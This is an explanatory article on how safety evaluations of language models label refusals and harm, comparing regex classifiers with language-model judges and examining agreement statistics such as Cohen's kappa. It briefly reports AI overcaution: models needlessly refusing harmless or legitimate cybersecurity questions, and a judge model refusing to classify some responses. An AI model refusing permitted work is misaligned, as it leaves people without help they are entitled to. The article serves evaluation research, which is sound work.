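# General-purpose language models as safety judges: agreement with regex classifiers, blinding, and the detection of small effects

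## What a safety judge labels, and how

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with building a weapon. To test how well the training works, researchers send a model a set of prompts and examine its responses. The refusal rate is the share of responses in which the model declined. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreaks, or attempts to get round the training, that succeeded. A person or a program has to label each response before either rate can be calculated, so two labellers can give different rates for the same responses.

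People can label responses, but studies now involve thousands of them, and most rely on an automatic labeller, or safety judge. The cheapest kind is a regex classifier, a program that searches the response for fixed patterns such as "I can't help" (many papers call this keyword or string matching). A generalist judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to label responses, with no special training for the job. A specialist classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a model trained only to flag unsafe content. Most experiments use these labels to compare conditions. A condition is the experimental setting that produced a response, such as a model version, a prompt change or a way of running the model on a server.

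### Refusal and harm

A refusal label records whether the response declined the request, and a harm label records whether its content is harmful. On openly malicious prompts, one label usually predicts the other, since a refusal contains nothing dangerous. This link breaks down on harmless prompts. If someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program and the model declines, the response is a refusal and its content is safe, but an answer would have been safe too.

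*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of how training methods shape refusal, shows how much the two labels can differ. It tested a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2-9B on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The refusal rate was 36.0% by string matching and 0.0% by Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard's labels were correct for a harm classifier, because a needless refusal is safe content.

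In the reverse case, a model accepts a harmful request but gives useless information. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) describes this as extremely frequent with small models and nearly impossible to judge, even for people. Such a response counts as a successful attack if the judge labels refusal, but may well count as harmless if the judge labels harm. Some evaluations therefore keep several counts. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, separates requests that the surrounding system blocked with an error, refusals that the model wrote, and harmless outputs that involved no refusal.

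*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes refusals on safety grounds from those where the model lacks the ability or the information. "I can't open that file" is a refusal of the second kind, but a regex built around "I can't" matches both. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) codes responses by what they deliver, because models sometimes say they are refusing and then answer, or the other way round. A response is full compliance if it delivers the requested output, partial compliance if it delivers a recognisable part, and non-compliance otherwise.

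### Inside a regex classifier

A regular expression, or regex, is a compact notation for text patterns. The pattern `could be (used|misused) for` matches a response that contains either "could be used for" or "could be misused for". A regex classifier checks a response against a list of such patterns and usually returns "refused" if any of them matches.

Many current lists of refusal strings descend from the one Zou and colleagues published in 2023 with AdvBench, a benchmark that includes 500 harmful requests written as instructions. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) followed their rule and printed 27 strings. Most are predictable ("I'm sorry", "I cannot", "As an AI"), but the list also includes "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". The method works to the extent that models reuse standard refusal templates learned in training, which is the rationale *Steering Multimodal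 Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) gives for its own list. The paper acknowledges that its list suits English and the particular models it tested.

Each phrase added to the list catches more refusals but also more ordinary answers. *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) dropped "As an AI" because it kept appearing in helpful answers. By contrast, the list in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) includes "creativity", "positivity", "self-care" and "awesome coffee". The paper applies this list to harmless queries, where a cheerful and complete answer could easily contain one of those terms.

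The program normalises the text before matching. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals of legitimate cybersecurity questions, ignores case, for example. The program should also treat straight and curly apostrophes as the same character, because a pattern with a straight apostrophe misses "can’t" with a curly one. The paper lists the pattern `i can't help|assist|provide`, which would match any response containing the word "provide" if a programmer ran it exactly as printed, without brackets.

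The result also depends on which part of the response the program searches. The 2024 early-exit paper generated only the first 64 tokens of most responses (a token is a word or piece of a word), so its search covered little more than the opening. That suited older models such as Llama 2, which refused with nearly fixed openings, but Qwen 3 begins its visible reasoning with "Okay," whether or not it goes on to refuse, as *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* points out. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* had to strip out such reasoning before matching. An opening-only search also misses responses that start to comply and then refuse, though these seem to be rare. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found 31 among 8,512 refusals from seven models. Searching the whole response catches these responses but also matches every caveat near the end of a full answer.

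A regex classifier also has a default label for responses that match nothing on its list. Under the AdvBench rule the default is compliance, which counts as a successful attack in a jailbreak study, so any refusal or meaningless response that the list misses inflates the attack success rate. *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives two examples, the refusal "I think it's illegal to do so" and a response consisting of "####". The AdvBench list would have caught the first through the word "illegal" and missed the second. A default can also err in the other direction. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of models trying to break into a test system, the software recorded most server errors as refusals. All 91 "refusals" by Claude were messages that the server was overloaded.

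### Inside a generalist judge

A generalist judge answers a written question about a response instead of matching the response against a list of phrases. Its prompt contains the user's request, the model's response, instructions that define the labels, and the set of answers the judge may give. Including the request is an advantage over most regex classifiers, which search only the response, because whether a response is a refusal depends on what the user asked for.

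Researchers were already using such graders alongside keyword lists by early 2024. The judge prompt in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* asked for one of five harmfulness ratings, from "A (Very Harmful)" to "E (No Harmful at All)". Prompts have since grown longer, and the one Li and colleagues wrote has about 6,000 tokens of definitions and decision rules, followed by 25 examples with human labels. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) ask the judge six yes-or-no questions about each response, including separate questions on refusal and safety, and request a one-line reason for each answer. Researchers can blind the judge by not telling it which condition produced the response it is labelling.

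A language model normally chooses each token by a weighted random draw, so the same judge can label the same response differently on two runs. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the likeliest token, which makes labels nearly repeatable, though tiny numerical differences can still change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. *Conclusive Report 138-143*, part of a series of technical reports on how serving settings affect safety, describes responses that changed from refusal to compliance when the server processed more requests at once. A judge's labels could change for the same reason. Vishnubhotla and colleagues left the temperature at its default, so some of the inconsistency mentioned in their title may come from the random draw.

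The judge answers in text, and a short program extracts the label. Li and colleagues require the answer in JSON, a structured format with a named field for each label, and add a notes field in which the judge can record uncertainty. The program needs a rule for answers that fit no permitted label. Some of these answers are refusals that result from the judge's own safety training. The judge in that study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, refused to classify 0.5% of the responses. The missing responses are probably among the most harmful, and 0.5% is too many to ignore in an experiment looking for a difference of one percentage point.

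Many prompts also permit "unclear", an option that human reviewers need too. The review rules in *Conclusive Report 138-143* include a "borderline" verdict for cases on which reasonable reviewers could disagree, and one of the report's examples seems to qualify. The response opens by calling the making of explosives dangerous and illegal, then begins a sentence about the chemistry involved. The report treats it as a refusal that the regex missed, but a reader could as easily agree with the regex that it is not a refusal. von Recum and colleagues handled such cases by vote, counting a response as a refusal if the share of human annotators who called it one reached a threshold. With four annotators, a threshold of 0.5 requires two votes and a threshold of 0.75 requires three. A researcher with a single automatic judge can't use a vote and has to drop the unclear responses, assign them all to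 one label, or read them.

A specialist classifier doesn't need a prompt written for it. It takes the conversation and returns one of the categories it was trained on, which for Llama Guard are safe and unsafe. This makes it convenient for labeling harm but, as the XSTest figures show, unsuitable for labeling refusals. A generalist judge can label either harm or refusals when its prompt is reworded, so its labels depend on the prompt's wording.

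### From flat refusals to safe completions

The text these labellers read has been changing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), which OpenAI published in August 2025, describes a training method used in GPT-5. Earlier training taught models to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse, so the result could depend on how the request was worded. The older model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

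The newer method rewards the output. One grader scores the response for safety, *s*, and another for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product *h* × *s*. An unsafe response gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. The model gets the highest reward by answering fully when that is safe, giving general information without operational detail when a full answer would be unsafe, and otherwise declining with a reason and an alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move away from bare refusals and towards explanations and safer alternatives.

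Regex classifiers now have fewer stock phrases to match, though some phrases have declined more than others. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%, so "I'm sorry" is now nearly useless as a marker of refusal for these models. Across all 16 models, however, 90% of refusals still contained an explicit statement such as "I can't help with that" or "I won't write that", so a list of those phrases is still somewhat useful. A match has also become less informative, because about 39% of refusals went on to offer a substantive alternative. For example, GPT-5's answer to the pyrotechnics question in OpenAI's paper opens with "Sorry—I can't help" and then offers safety standards and a checklist for suppliers.

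### One request, five responses

The table gives five possible responses to a user who asks a model to write a fake doctor's note to skip work. The regex column applies the patterns of Campbell and colleagues, with "complied" as the default. The other columns show how a competent generalist judge would answer when asked whether the response declined the request ("unclear" is allowed) and whether the content was harmful.

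| Response | Regex classifier | Judge: refusal label | Judge: harm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | refused | refused | harmless |
| "A forged note could cost you your job. Ask your manager for a day off instead." | complied | refused | harmless |
| "A fake note could be used for fraud, so be careful. Here it is: To whom it may concern…" | refused | complied | harmful |
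| "A genuine sick note gives the date of the visit and the length of the absence. Your clinic can issue one." | complied | complied | harmless |
| "The first stethoscope was a wooden tube." | complied | unclear | harmless |

Both labellers count two refusals in five responses (40%), but they agree on only two of the five labels. The regex misses the refusal that lacks a stock phrase and counts the disclaimer on the forged note as a refusal, so these two errors cancel in the total. If the researcher drops the unclear response, the judge's refusal rate rises to 50%.

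The wording of the judge's prompt matters most for the safe partial answer about genuine notes. That answer never declines anything, so the label "complied" is defensible. Under the rule of Li and colleagues, both it and the stethoscope remark are non-compliant, because the user asked for a note and got none. A judge using that rule would report four non-compliant responses out of five.

### Sensitivity, specificity and J

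A labeller's overall refusal rate is a poor measure of its accuracy, because missed refusals and false ones can cancel out. The usual remedy is to count the two kinds of error separately on responses whose true labels are known, in practice from careful human reading. For example, a set of 100 imaginary responses might contain 40 true refusals.

| | Judge: refused | Judge: not refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
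| True refusal | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Not a refusal | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true refusals that the judge labels as refusals, here 36/40 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of true non-refusals that it labels as non-refusals, here 48/60 = 0.80. Youden's index, written J, combines them:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.90 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.70

A perfect labeller has a J of 1. A labeller that returns "refused" equally often for refusals and for everything else has a J of 0, whether it labels at random or gives every response the same label. In the table, the judge reports a refusal rate of 48% when the true rate is 40%, because it wrongly labelled 12 responses as refusals and missed only 4 real ones.

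Published figures sometimes allow the same calculation for a real classifier. *Defensive Refusal Bias* compares its regex classifier with the majority vote of three of its authors, who labelled 200 responses by hand. The regex found refusals in 50.0% of the responses and the humans in 35.0%, and the two agreed on 80.0%. That makes 100 regex refusals, 70 human ones and 40 disagreements, which is possible only if the regex wrongly flagged 35 responses and missed 5. Its sensitivity was therefore 65/70, or 0.93, its specificity 95/130, or 0.73, and its J about 0.66. Some of the false alarms probably occurred because two of the regex patterns match "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which are ordinary phrases in answers to questions about computer security.

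## What Cohen's kappa measures and what it hides

People usually read and label only a small share of a study's responses, often a couple of hundred. An automatic labeller handles the rest, and a common check is to run a second one over the same responses and see how often the two agree. Raw agreement, the share of responses to which both give the same label, can be high by chance. Two programs that each label a random 95% of responses "refused" will agree on about 90% of them (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). Cohen's kappa (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

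### The formula

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is raw agreement and pe is chance agreement, meaning the agreement two labellers would reach if each kept its own refusal rate but handed out its labels independently of the other. With two labels and refusal rates q1 and q2,

pe = q1·q2 + (1 − q1)(1 − q2)

The numerator of κ is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and worse than chance gives a negative number. The teaching page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* proves that κ is lower than raw agreement unless the labellers agree on everything.

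*Multi-Judge Reliability for Refusal-Axis Safety Classification* (Kadadekar, 2026) gives the figures for two general-purpose judges, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, on one large set of responses.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Responses with a usable label from both judges | 12,809 |
| Responses with the same label from both | 10,860 |
| Raw agreement, po | 0.848 |
| Chance agreement, pe | 0.508 |
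| κ = (0.848 − 0.508) / (1 − 0.508) | 0.69 |

Chance agreement is worth checking because it depends only on how often each labeller uses each label. It can be 0.508 only if at least one judge split its labels almost evenly. Counts elsewhere in the same report suggest that neither did, since Llama 3.1 called about 20% of the responses unsafe and Gemma 3 about 29%. Those rates would put chance agreement near 0.63 and κ near 0.59. The two sets of figures can't both be right, so the κ of 0.69 is safer to use as an example of the arithmetic than as a measurement of these judges.

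### The Landis and Koch bands

Papers usually translate κ into words with a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*.

| Label | Range of κ |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | above 0.80 |
| Substantial | above 0.60, up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | above 0.40, up to 0.60 |
| Fair | above 0.20, up to 0.40 |
| Slight | from 0 to 0.20 |
| Poor | negative |

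Landis and Koch called the divisions in their scale "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing a single example, in which two neurologists sorted patient records into four grades of certainty that the patient had multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the 149 records from Winnipeg, with a κ of about 0.21.

That example doesn't show how much labelling error a safety experiment can tolerate. Two judges with "substantial" agreement might be good enough to show that one model refuses 40 percentage points more often than another, but useless for detecting a difference of one point. The same pair of judges has "substantial" agreement on one version of the Gemma and Llama figures above and "moderate" agreement on the other, and these labels add no information to the number.

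### Why κ falls when one label dominates

Suppose two labellers each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9, and their errors are independent. They give the same label when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree on 82% of responses whatever the prevalence of refusals, but their κ changes with that prevalence.

| True share of refusals | Share each labels "refused" | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
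|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 95% | 86% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 89% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

When 95% of the responses are refusals, each labeller returns "refused" 86% of the time, and two labellers choosing at random at that rate would agree on 76% of responses. The real labellers achieve only 6 of the 24 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance. In 1990 the physician Alvan Feinstein and the statistician Domenic Cicchetti called this combination of high agreement and low κ a paradox, a name still in use. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) plots similar curves for several levels of accuracy and reports that the effect becomes evident at a prevalence of about 60%.

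Refusal experiments are often far beyond that point. A well-trained model refuses nearly every openly malicious request and almost no harmless ones, so the labels for a set of either kind are lopsided. If further training raised a model's refusal rate from 80% to 99%, κ between the two labellers in the table would drop from 0.53 to 0.07, even though neither had become less accurate.

*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) reports a real example of the paradox. Young and Moody asked five language models whether each of 6,675 prompts requested working malicious code or only knowledge about it, and measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, a relative of Cohen's κ for more than two labellers. The prompts came from eight published collections. In four of them, at least 99% of the prompts were code requests by majority vote, and κ was slightly below zero in all four even though average pairwise agreement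 ranged from 0.850 to 0.989.

| Prompt collection | Prompts | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 320 | 0.989 | −0.006 |
| RMCBench | 473 | 0.975 | −0.012 |
| ASTRA | 1,995 | 0.925 | −0.020 |
| RedCode | 160 | 0.850 | −0.081 |
| CySecBench | 1,820 | 0.839 | 0.664 |

RedCode and CySecBench have almost the same raw agreement, but CySecBench contains plenty of both kinds of prompt. On RedCode, all five judges said "code" for 100 prompts, and a single judge dissented on each of the other 60. Kappa is negative there because the judges agreed slightly less than they would have if those 60 dissenting labels had been scattered at random, which would sometimes have put two on the same prompt.

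Young and Moody call κ uninformative on these four collections and recommend relying on raw agreement there, printed next to κ. Reporting both is sensible, but the low κ carries some information. A collection with almost no knowledge requests can't be used to test whether the judges would recognise one, and raw agreement of 0.989 can give the false impression that this has been tested.

Raw agreement and κ can rank benchmarks differently. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tests language models as judges on several benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro has slightly higher raw agreement with the reference answers on JudgeBench (0.964) than on RewardBench (0.956), but a lower κ (0.841 against 0.898). On MT-Bench, its raw agreement is 0.849 and its κ is only 0.511. The raw figures leave out ties, so part of the gap between raw agreement and κ may come from how ties are treated rather than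 from the correction for chance.

### PABAK and Gwet's AC1

Statisticians have proposed replacements for κ that don't collapse in this way. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin suggested the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, in 1993. It fixes chance agreement at one half, so that for two labels

PABAK = 2po − 1

The two labellers in the earlier example get a PABAK of 0.64 at every prevalence because PABAK only rescales raw agreement. It therefore provides no information that raw agreement lacks.

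AC1, a coefficient from the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as κ but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet reasoned that labellers agree by chance only on items where they guess. For two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two labellers' refusal rates. This value is never more than 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as one label becomes dominant, whereas the chance term in κ grows towards 1. For the labellers in the example, AC1 rises from 0.64 at 50% prevalence to 0.76 at 95%. The rise depends on the assumption that labellers guess less often when one label dominates, which the labels alone can't confirm.

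The main case against both adjustments is that they can give a high score to a labeller that does nothing. Kadadekar's report contains a real example. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both labelled 94 responses to AdvBench prompts, and Llama 3.1 gave every one the same label. The two agreed on 73 of the 94, or 78%, simply because GPT-4o used that label 73 times. Chance agreement is then also 78%, and κ is exactly 0. PABAK for the same labels is 0.55, and AC1 works out to 0.72. On this set Llama 3.1 did not distinguish between any two responses, and of the three statistics only κ reflects that. (It may still have been right about most of them, since models refuse most AdvBench prompts.)

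If 95% of responses are refusals, a program that labels every response "refused" agrees with a perfect labeller 95% of the time. Its PABAK is 0.90 and its AC1 is 0.95, but its J and κ are both 0.

Medical researchers have faced the same choice. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders, some of which were rare in the sample. For several diagnoses, κ was 0 while AC1 was between 0.86 and 0.89. AC1 stayed close to raw agreement throughout, which is a strength or a defect depending on whether the reader trusts raw agreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025), a review, notes that AC1 and κ values are not comparable, so an AC1 of 0.72 can't be called "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale.

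The best remedy is to publish the four counts behind the statistic: how many responses both labellers called refusals, how many neither did, how many only the first did, and how many only the second did. Readers can then compute any of these coefficients and see how many examples of the rarer label there were.

### One-sided disagreement

κ has another odd property, which matters when the refusal rate is the quantity of interest. The two imaginary pairs of labellers below each labelled 100 responses.

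| | Both "refused" | Only A "refused" | Only B "refused" | Neither | A's refusal rate | B's refusal rate | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced disagreement | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 70% | 0.13 |
| One-sided disagreement | 45 | 35 | 5 | 15 | 80% | 50% | 0.20 |

Both pairs agree on 60 responses. In the second pair, A would report a refusal rate 30 percentage points higher than B's. Yet that pair has the higher κ, because labellers whose rates differ this much would agree less often by chance.

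Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues object to κ for this reason in *Judging the Judges* (2024). The chance term in κ adjusts for the difference between the two labellers' rates, even though that difference is part of what the researcher wants to measure. After an early version of the paper, they replaced κ with Scott's π (1955), which calculates chance agreement from the average of the two rates. Scott's π is 0.12 for both pairs in the table. When raw agreement is high, the two rates must be close, so π and κ are nearly equal.

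*Judging the Judges* also shows that agreement statistics are only loosely related to the final score. Thirteen judge models graded answers to 400 trivia questions from nine models, some of which were also judges. Human graders almost always agree on this task. Some judges matched the human labels on more than 90% of answers but still gave a model a score more than 10 points away from the human one. Judges with a π above 0.80 stayed within about 5 points, so chance-corrected agreement was a better indicator of score accuracy than percent agreement. However, a 5-point error would still obscure many of the effects that safety researchers look for.

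A judge with low agreement can still rank models accurately. A plain string search for the reference answer had a π of only 0.64, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as the humans did (rank correlation 0.99) because it made similar errors on all of them.

### What pooling does to κ

Researchers often calculate a single κ over several sets of prompts, which can raise it well above the value for any one set. Suppose the same two labellers, with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, label a set of malicious prompts with 95% refusals and an equally large set of harmless prompts with 5%. Their κ is 0.25 on each set. Over both sets together, the prevalence is 50% and κ is 0.64. Most of the increase comes from the labellers' ability to tell a mostly refused set from a mostly answered one, which is easy and may have nothing to do with the hard cases in either. Similarly, Young and Moody report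 an overall κ of 0.767 for their whole prompt bank, although κ is below zero in four of its collections.

Pooling tasks with different label sets can also raise κ without any change in the judges' labels. Suppose two judges label 100 responses as "refused" or "complied" and another 100 as "truthful" or "untruthful". In each task, both judges use the two labels equally often and agree on 80% of responses, so chance agreement is 0.5 and κ is 0.6. If a program pools all 200 responses and treats the four words as four possible labels, each label has a frequency of one quarter, so chance agreement falls to 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 and κ rises to 0.73. This happens because the pooled calculation treats all four labels as possible for every response, although the instructions allowed only two, so a judge could never have called a refusal "untruthful".

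This seems to have happened in a published figure. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, a study of compressed models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3 agreed on 89.9% of 11,470 responses, with a κ of 0.873. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement that these numbers imply:

pe = (po − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.899 − 0.873) / (1 − 0.873) ≈ 0.20

Two labels can't produce a value that low here. If two labellers disagree on 10.1% of responses, their refusal rates can differ by at most 10.1 points, and chance agreement is then at least 0.495. The highest κ that two labels allow at 89.9% agreement is 0.80. (In general the ceiling is po² / (1 + (1 − po)²).)

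A likely explanation is that the study pooled its four tasks when calculating κ and treated their three pairs of labels (refusal or compliance, truthful or untruthful, and unbiased or biased) as six separate labels. This would lower chance agreement to about the implied level. The study reports raw agreement for each task but only one κ, so the table adds the highest κ possible for each task, given its raw agreement and two labels.

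| Task | Raw agreement | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|
| Bias questions (BBQ) | 98.0% | 0.96 |
| Refusal of harmful requests (AdvBench) | 91.1% | 0.82 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 86.1% | 0.73 |
| Questions inviting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 73.8% | 0.51 |

The two refusal tasks therefore have κ values of at most 0.82 and 0.73. The actual values are probably lower, because these maximums assume that both labels are about equally common. Using 0.873 as the reliability of the refusal labels would overstate it.

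### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement between two labellers depends on how accurate each one is, and the relation is exact if their errors are independent. Independence here means that, among true refusals, a mistake by one labeller does not change the probability of a mistake by the other, and the same holds among non-refusals.

Let p be the prevalence of refusals, and let labeller 1 have sensitivity s1, specificity c1 and J1 = s1 + c1 − 1, with matching symbols for labeller 2. Both return "refused" on a share of responses equal to

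p·s1·s2 + (1 − p)(1 − c1)(1 − c2)

Chance alone would give q1·q2, where q1 = p·s1 + (1 − p)(1 − c1) and q2 has the same form. Subtracting one from the other and simplifying leaves p(1 − p)·J1·J2. The labellers also agree on "not refused" more often than chance, by the same amount, so

po − pe = 2·J1·J2·p(1 − p)

The denominator of κ, 1 − pe, equals q1 + q2 − 2·q1·q2. Dividing gives

κ = 2·J1·J2·p(1 − p) / (q1 + q2 − 2·q1·q2)

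Campbell and colleagues compared a regex classifier with a human vote, and their results can be used to check this formula. If the vote is treated as the truth, J2 = 1 and q2 = p. The regex had a J of 0.66 and labelled 50% of responses as refusals, against 35% for the humans. The formula gives κ = 2 × 0.66 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.5 = 0.60, the same value that the first formula gives for their 80% raw agreement.

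When half the responses are refusals and each labeller's sensitivity equals its specificity, the formula reduces to

κ = J1·J2

A κ of 0.4 can then come from two labellers that are each right about 82% of the time (J = 0.63), or from one that is right 97.5% of the time (J = 0.95) and another that is right 71% of the time (J = 0.42). So if a regex classifier and a generalist judge have a κ of 0.4, the judge could be nearly perfect or no better than the regex. The difference matters because J, not κ, determines how much labelling error shrinks a measured effect, as a later section shows.

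Prevalence adds to the ambiguity. Two labellers with a J of 0.8 each produce a κ of 0.25 when 95% of responses are refusals, and so do two with a J of 0.5 each when half are. Even the full table of four counts doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it contains only three independent numbers once the total is fixed, while the formula has five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. Researchers have to get the missing information elsewhere, usually from human labels.

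### Shared errors

The assumption that labellers err independently is often false, and shared mistakes raise κ without improving accuracy. Suppose half the responses are refusals and two judges are each right 90% of the time, equally often on refusals and non-refusals. Their κ is 0.64 if their errors are independent and 1 if they make exactly the same errors, although their accuracy is 90% in both cases.

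| Share of responses that both judges get wrong | Raw agreement | κ | Accuracy of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.82 | 0.64 | 90% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |

Applying κ = J1·J2 to the middle row gives an estimated J of about 0.89 for each judge, but the true value is 0.80.

Shared errors have obvious sources. Two regex classifiers whose lists both come from AdvBench will miss the same refusals. Two language models given the same prompt may both misread its vague parts, such as how to classify a safe partial answer. In the study of compressed models, Kadadekar warns that Claude and Gemma could share blind spots, especially for harmful answers wrapped in disclaimers.

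The agreement among the five judges in *Code as a Weapon*, for example, is hard to interpret. Four of them agreed closely, with κ between 0.80 and 0.87 for each pair. The fifth, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had a κ of only 0.63 to 0.73 with the others and labelled fewer prompts as code requests. Nemotron may have been the least accurate. But the other four could also have shared a tendency to see code requests where there were none, in which case a majority vote would have made their shared errors the official labels.

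## Direct comparisons of regex classifiers and language-model judges

*Technical Report 148* (Kadadekar, 2026), the source of the Gemma and Llama figures in the previous section, directly compares language-model judges with a regex classifier that labelled every response. Kadadekar collected labels from several automatic labellers for 13,724 stored responses from an earlier experiment. The responses cover five task families and came from three small models: Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and with 3 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion.

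| Task family | Responses | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3,000 | openly harmful requests |
| JailbreakBench behaviours | 1,700 | another standard set of harmful requests |
| Jailbreak amplification | 2,960 | harmful requests inside known jailbreak templates |
| BBQ | 4,364 | questions that invite a stereotyped answer |
| TruthfulQA | 1,700 | questions that invite a common misconception |

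Only the first three families are about refusal, and they make up 56% of the responses. Kadadekar prompted the judge to label these responses as full refusal, partial refusal, compliance or unclear. The other two families had their own labels, such as "biased" and "unbiased". Kadadekar then dropped the unclear labels and reduced the rest to "safe" or "unsafe", counting refusals as safe.

The generalist judges were Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's rate limits slowed the GPT-4o run to about one response a minute, and Kadadekar stopped it after 100 responses. GPT-4o produced 94 usable labels, all on AdvBench.

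| Pair | Responses | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex and Gemma 3 | 13,676 | 73.4% | 0.36 |
| Regex and Llama 3.1 | 12,817 | 58.8% | 0.08 |
| Regex and GPT-4o | 94 | 91.5% | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 | 12,809 | 84.8% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 and GPT-4o | 94 | 95.7% | 0.88 |

The two local language models agree with each other far more than either agrees with the regex, even if the doubtful 0.69 is replaced by about 0.59, the value implied by the judges' label counts.

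These figures are less precise than the number of responses suggests. Kadadekar gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.38 for agreement between the regex and Gemma, which treats the 13,676 responses as independent. But the source experiment ran only 518 safety prompts, repeating them under different serving settings and always at temperature 0, so many of the responses must be near or exact copies of one another. In *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), an earlier study in the same series, about nine in ten outputs stayed exactly the same when the server processed more requests at once.

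### Agreement depends on the task

On the same 94 responses, GPT-4o and Gemma each agreed with the regex 86 times, with a κ of 0.78, so GPT-4o's higher published κ is not explained by its being a stronger judge. Gemma's κ falls to 0.36 on the full set because the full set contains harder tasks.

A software error in the first version of the analysis shows the same thing. The program discarded every response that GPT-4o hadn't labelled, leaving 100 responses, on which the κ between the regex and Gemma was 0.81. Kadadekar noticed the error because the source experiment had reported a much lower κ for the same two labellers.

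That figure, 0.43, comes from *Technical Report 145* (Kadadekar, 2026), which tested whether storing a model's short-term memory at lower precision weakens its refusals. The report also gives raw agreement for each task, but not κ. The regex refusal rates in its baseline run limit the possible values of κ. On AdvBench, for example, the regex found 242 refusals in 300 responses and disagreed with Gemma on 29, so Gemma must have found between 213 and 271 refusals. This puts κ between 0.62 and 0.74. The table shows the same calculation for the other tasks, assuming that the agreement figures describe the baseline run, as their counts suggest.

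| Task | Responses | Raw agreement | Possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 300 | 90.3% | 0.62 to 0.74 |
| JailbreakBench behaviours | 150 | 79.3% | 0.49 to 0.60 |
| Jailbreak amplification | 360 | 74.4% | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| BBQ | 593 | 68.8% | −0.18 to 0.32 |
| TruthfulQA | 146 | 69.9% | not calculable |

(The TruthfulQA scorer awards partial marks, so its average score doesn't reveal how many answers it counted as safe.)

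Agreement is fairly good on openly harmful requests, weaker on jailbreaks, and poor on questions about bias. In Report 148, Kadadekar also gives κ by task for Gemma and Llama, from 0.58 on BBQ to 0.73 on AdvBench, but marks these values as estimates not computed by the software. The AdvBench estimate looks too high, because Llama gave the same label to all 94 responses that GPT-4o labelled.

Report 148 describes the gap between the κ values of 0.43 and 0.36 as "within expected sampling drift". Sampling can't explain the gap if, as Kadadekar says, the two reports used the same records. The regex labels came from the same code and the Gemma labels from the same file, so a correct calculation would give the same κ both times. Kadadekar also suggests that the two programs treated unclear labels differently, but Gemma returned only 48 unclear labels, which could change κ by at most about 0.01.

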